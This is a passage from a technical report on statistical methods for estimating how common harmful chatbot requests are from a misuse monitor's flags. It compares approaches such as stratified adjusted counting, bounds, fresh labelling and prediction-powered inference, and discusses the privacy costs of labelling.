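6. Apply the final classifiers to live traffic and add up their flagged shares, each multiplied by the distance between its threshold and the one below.

If every classifier is optimal and the thresholds are close enough together, the result equals the PCC estimate. The spacing matters a great deal for rare harms. With thresholds 0.05 apart, probing would give 2.6% in the example, because no threshold is low enough to flag the ordinary requests and probing rounds down the posteriors of the other kinds of request. With thresholds 0.001 apart, it would give 3.4%. The developer could save work by spacing the thresholds closely only near zero.

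Probing doesn't weaken the assumption of covariate shift, and its classifiers still need the full requests as input. Its advantage may be that good yes/no classifiers are easier to train than models that give accurate probabilities. Tasche notes that nobody has thoroughly tested probing for estimating prevalence.

### ACC within strata

All the methods above assume that the posteriors for full requests stay fixed. A developer who doubts this may still be able to use ACC by dividing traffic into groups, or *strata*, within which the error rates are stable. Tasche gives the example of an infection test whose overall sensitivity and specificity differ between two populations but stay the same among patients of the same age group and gender.

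This assumes *sparse joint shift*, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2022. Within each stratum, harmful requests must look the same as before, and so must harmless ones, but the stratum's size and the prevalence inside it may change. Prior probability shift is the special case with a single stratum.

For each stratum t, the developer applies ACC with the error rates measured on the validation requests in t. It then averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of live traffic:

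overall prevalence = sum over t of (live share of t × prevalence in t)

Suppose the validation set of 100,000 requests comes partly from a study app, whose users ask many innocent questions about chemicals. The prevalence of harmful requests is 2% both in the app and elsewhere. Later the app's traffic doubles, and the prevalence outside the app rises to 4%.

| | Study app | Other products | All traffic |
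|---|---|---|---|
| Validation requests | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| True-positive rate in validation | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False-positive rate in validation | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| Live requests | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged share of live traffic | 26.2% | 7.6% | 15.0% |
| ACC estimate | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| True live prevalence | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

ACC on the pooled traffic gives 8.6%, because it counts the app's extra false alarms as misuse. Averaging the two separate estimates gives 0.40 × 2.0% + 0.60 × 4.0% = 3.2%, which is correct. Comparing the pooled and stratified estimates also tests the assumption of prior probability shift without labels. If the assumption holds, the two estimates should agree apart from sampling error, however the developer chooses the strata, so a gap this large rules it out.

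Product, country and account age are convenient strata because the developer can record them without keeping the text. But finding the right strata is an open problem. Tasche considers sparse joint shift promising only where theory suggests suitable strata, and doubts the two existing methods of searching for them. Each stratum also needs its own labelled harmless requests, since small errors in its false-positive rate can badly distort the estimate.

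Dividing requests into explicit, ambiguous and ordinary strata doesn't help when explicit requests triple. The division would satisfy the assumption, but the monitor flags every explicit request, whether harmful or not. Its true and false positive rates in that stratum are both 1, so ACC divides zero by zero. The developer needs a flag that still carries some information about harm within each stratum.

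### Why a combined assumption is too weak

It would be convenient to have a single assumption that covered both covariate shift and prior probability shift, so that the developer didn't have to choose. *Factorizable joint shift* does cover both. It assumes that the change in how common each combination of request and label is can be split into two factors:

live frequency / validation frequency = u(request) × v(label)

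This is covariate shift if v is constant and prior probability shift if u is constant. When both vary, every request's odds of being harmful change by the same unknown factor, which can't be estimated from unlabelled traffic. In the month when explicit requests tripled, the same live requests are consistent with a prevalence of 2.5%, 3.4% or 4.5%, depending on whether the factor is one half, 1 or 2.

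Tasche reports a stronger result for problems with two classes. Whatever the validation data and live requests look like, each prevalence strictly between 0 and 1 fits them under some choice of factor. The developer can get an estimate by fixing the factor, but that amounts to making the choice that the combined assumption seemed to make unnecessary.

### Weighted corrections from research on networks

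Another approach is to keep ACC but update its error rates for the new mix of requests. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025) developed this for networks, such as scientific papers that cite each other, in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*. A classifier's error rates may differ between labelled papers from the whole network and new papers from a single region of it. The method, *structural importance sampling*, gives more weight to labelled papers close to the new ones when measuring those rates.

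The same arithmetic works for requests. After explicit requests tripled, weighting the validation data raises the true-positive rate from 0.85 to 0.912 and lowers the false-positive rate from 0.0847 to 0.0714. ACC then gives (0.10 − 0.0714) / (0.912 − 0.0714), or 3.4%. The developer could instead have counted the weighted labels to get the prevalence if the weights were exact. But if all the weights were equal, that count would return the old prevalence, while this method would reduce to ordinary ACC.

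In practice the weights are approximate, because the method estimates them from the distance between items. Damke and Hüllermeier drew test samples from neighbourhoods in five networks, with mixed results. For a classifier that did not use the links, weights based on random walks reduced the average error per label from 3.9 to 3.6 percentage points on a network of Amazon computer products. On the citation network CiteSeer, the same weights raised the error from 11.6 to 21.5 points.

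Damke and Hüllermeier's later paper, *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026), suggests why. They applied the weights to KDEy, the method that did best in Moreo's tests of prior probability shift. With one of their classifiers, the average error on CiteSeer was 5.2 points without weights, 10.2 points with the full weights, and 4.7 points when they mixed in 10% of a constant weight so that every labelled item counted. CiteSeer consists of many disconnected pieces, so the full weights can leave the estimate depending on a few items.

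A developer who weights requests by the similarity of their texts would face the same trade-off, and would also have to measure similarity using the details that matter for harm. Requests have no existing network of links, and Damke and Hüllermeier leave applications outside networks to future work.

### Bounds when only the summaries remain

A developer without the full live requests can still calculate how wrong PCC might be. The live posterior given a summary must lie between the lowest and highest posteriors of the full requests behind it. Therefore:

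sum over t of (live share of t × lowest posterior in t) ≤ prevalence ≤ sum over t of (live share of t × highest posterior in t)

When the monitor flags 10% of live traffic, the validation posteriors give the two extreme estimates of harmful-request prevalence from section 4, which are 1.3% if all the flagged requests are ambiguous and 8.3% if all are explicit. These bounds assume covariate shift for full requests and no unfamiliar kinds of request.

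The range is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty better than 2.0% with a narrow confidence interval. Outside knowledge can narrow it. If the explicit share of flagged requests has stayed between 5% and 40% in every month the developer has examined, and the developer assumes the same for this month, the range becomes 1.7% to 4.1%.

If the text alone determines whether a request is harmful, every posterior is 0 or 1, and the bounds are useless for any summary shared by harmful and harmless requests. The developer then has to assume a limit on how far the mix has changed. Suppose no type of request has grown more than twice as fast as any other type with the same summary. The odds of harm given a summary can then have at most doubled or halved. For a validation posterior of 0.17, this puts the live posterior between 0.09 and 0.29 and the prevalence between 1.1% and 3.5%. The factor of two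 is a judgement, which the developer could base on how much these odds changed between earlier labelled samples.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the error rates instead, but they do so to estimate how often a language model fails. They use a few human labels and many verdicts from a second model acting as judge. They find the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that together best explain the data, while keeping each error rate inside an interval calculated from the human labels. This makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the data into groups. When they set separate limits for groups of items on which the judge was more or less confident, it fell by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

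These gains are reductions in random error, because the human labels and the judge's verdicts cover samples from the same population. With old labels, the intervals could make the estimate worse. The validation set contains 98,000 harmless requests, so the 75% interval that Shen and colleagues use would limit the false-positive rate to between about 8.4% and 8.6%, but the live rate was 7.1% when explicit requests tripled. Shen and colleagues show that wrong limits cause a bias that remains however much data the developer collects. By their formula, at a prevalence of 2%, an error in the false-positive rate causes 49 times as much bias as an equal error in the true-positive rate.

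A developer could widen the limits to allow for change over time and report a range for prevalence instead of a best estimate. If the true-positive rate might be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95 and the false-positive rate from 0.07 to 0.09, a flagged share of 10% is compatible with a prevalence of 1.2% to 4.1%. The developer would again have to judge whether those limits are wide enough, given how much traffic can change.

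### Labelling some of the live traffic

Fresh labels make these judgements unnecessary. In the month when explicit requests tripled, suppose that the developer draws 400 flagged and 3,000 unflagged live requests at random and has people read them in full. It should find about 124 harmful requests in the first group and 10 in the second. The estimate is:

0.10 × 124/400 + 0.90 × 10/3,000 = 3.4%

with a 95% margin of about 0.5 percentage points. The calculation assumes neither covariate shift nor prior probability shift. The labels only have to be correct, and the sample random within each group.

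The developer could reduce the margin with the same number of labels by dividing them differently. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* recommends choosing what to label by Neyman allocation, which assigns more labels to groups that are large or whose labels vary a lot. Based on the old posteriors, this method would assign about 1,400 labels to flagged requests and 2,000 to unflagged ones, which would bring the margin down to about 0.3 points.

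Fresh labels also show what has changed. The posterior given a flag has risen from 0.17 to about 0.31, far more than chance would explain in a sample of 400. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* suggests comparing a second labelled sample with the first to see which properties stayed the same, then relying on those for similar data. Here the new labels would also show that the error rates had changed, so the developer should not rely on the old posterior or the old error rates.

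The prevalence of very rare categories is harder to estimate. Suppose 0.01% of requests belong to a category and the monitor catches 90% of them. Labelling flagged requests would measure those 90% well. But a sample of 3,000 unflagged requests would almost certainly contain no cases, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%, ten times the true prevalence. The labels would give a good lower bound but a poor upper one, unless the developer had a score that showed which unflagged requests to examine.

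### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, is another way to combine a few labels with many flags. It takes the flagged share and subtracts the average amount by which flags exceed labels in a labelled sample:

PPI estimate = flagged share of live traffic − average of (flag − label) in the labelled sample

where a flag counts as 1, no flag as 0, and the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the labelled sample comes from the same month's traffic, the excess is 6.6 points on average, and PPI gives 10% − 6.6% = 3.4%. If the developer uses the old validation set, the excess is 8 points, and PPI gives 2.0%.

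PPI needs labels from a sample that represents the live traffic, including its prevalence. The Rogan–Gladen formula (ACC) can also use labels from another period, or from a set that is half harmful by design, as long as the error rates are the same. When misuse doubled without changing in kind, Rogan–Gladen with the old labels gave the correct 4.0%. PPI with the same labels would give 11.5% − 8%, or 3.5%.

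*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan–Gladen for this reason, and says it is unbiased when the labelled and test data have different distributions. This holds only if the error rates are the same in both. The paper also proposes labelling about ten examples of each class first, then dividing the remaining labels between the classes to make the confidence interval as short as possible. For a rare harm, nearly all the remaining labels would go to harmless requests, because errors in the estimated false-positive rate matter most.

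If the labels are a random sample of the traffic itself, PPI is a better choice than Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has lower variance in large samples unless the classifier is perfect. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the flags by a factor chosen to reduce the variance further. In their test on human preferences between chatbot answers, with people's labels for 10% of the data, the 90% confidence intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 for PPI++. They left shifts between the labelled and unlabelled data to future work.

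The table compares the methods for the month with more explicit requests. The comparison uses 3,400 fresh labels and enough flags to make their sampling error negligible.

| Method | How the developer chooses the labelled requests | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | At random | 1.0 |
| PPI | At random | 0.9 |
| Harmful share of the labels alone | At random | 0.6 |
| PPI++ | At random | 0.5 |
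| Separate rates for flagged and unflagged requests | 400 flagged, 3,000 unflagged | 0.5 |
| Separate rates for flagged and unflagged requests | 1,400 flagged, 2,000 unflagged | 0.3 |

Plain PPI does worse here than ignoring the monitor, because most flags are false alarms and add noise. PPI++ avoids this by giving the flags less weight. For a yes/no flag, Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to learning the posterior given each flag value from the new labels and averaging it over the traffic, which is PCC with fresh posteriors. PCC on a flag therefore works well as long as the posteriors come from the traffic the developer wants to measure.

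### The privacy objection

The main objection to fresh labels is that people have to read live conversations. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and crimes, and developers introduced some of the summaries in section 3 so that staff would not see these details. A sample of 3,400 requests is tiny compared with a large chatbot's traffic, but the people in it still have their conversations read, and oversampling flagged requests selects some of the most sensitive ones.

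One alternative is to label only conversations that users have agreed to share. This protects privacy, but it may bring back the original problem, because people who mean harm have good reason not to share. If they agreed half as often as other users who sent similar requests, the estimate in the example would fall from 3.4% to 2.0%, the same wrong estimate the old posteriors produced.

A language model could instead read the full requests where they are stored and release only the counts. No person would see a conversation, but the model's false alarms would raise the estimate. Mislabeling 0.5% of the harmless unflagged requests as harmful would add about 0.45 percentage points. People could measure the model's error rates on conversations that users shared, but the developer would have to assume that the same rates apply to conversations that users kept private.

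The developer could also improve the summaries without making them more personal. In the example, recording whether a flagged request is explicit or ambiguous would be enough to correct PCC, and this reveals far less about the user than the request does. To find which details to record, the developer could take labelled validation requests with the same summary, group them by one additional detail, and compare the share of harmful requests in each group. This comparison needs no live conversations, but it could miss a detail that only began to matter after the validation data were collected.
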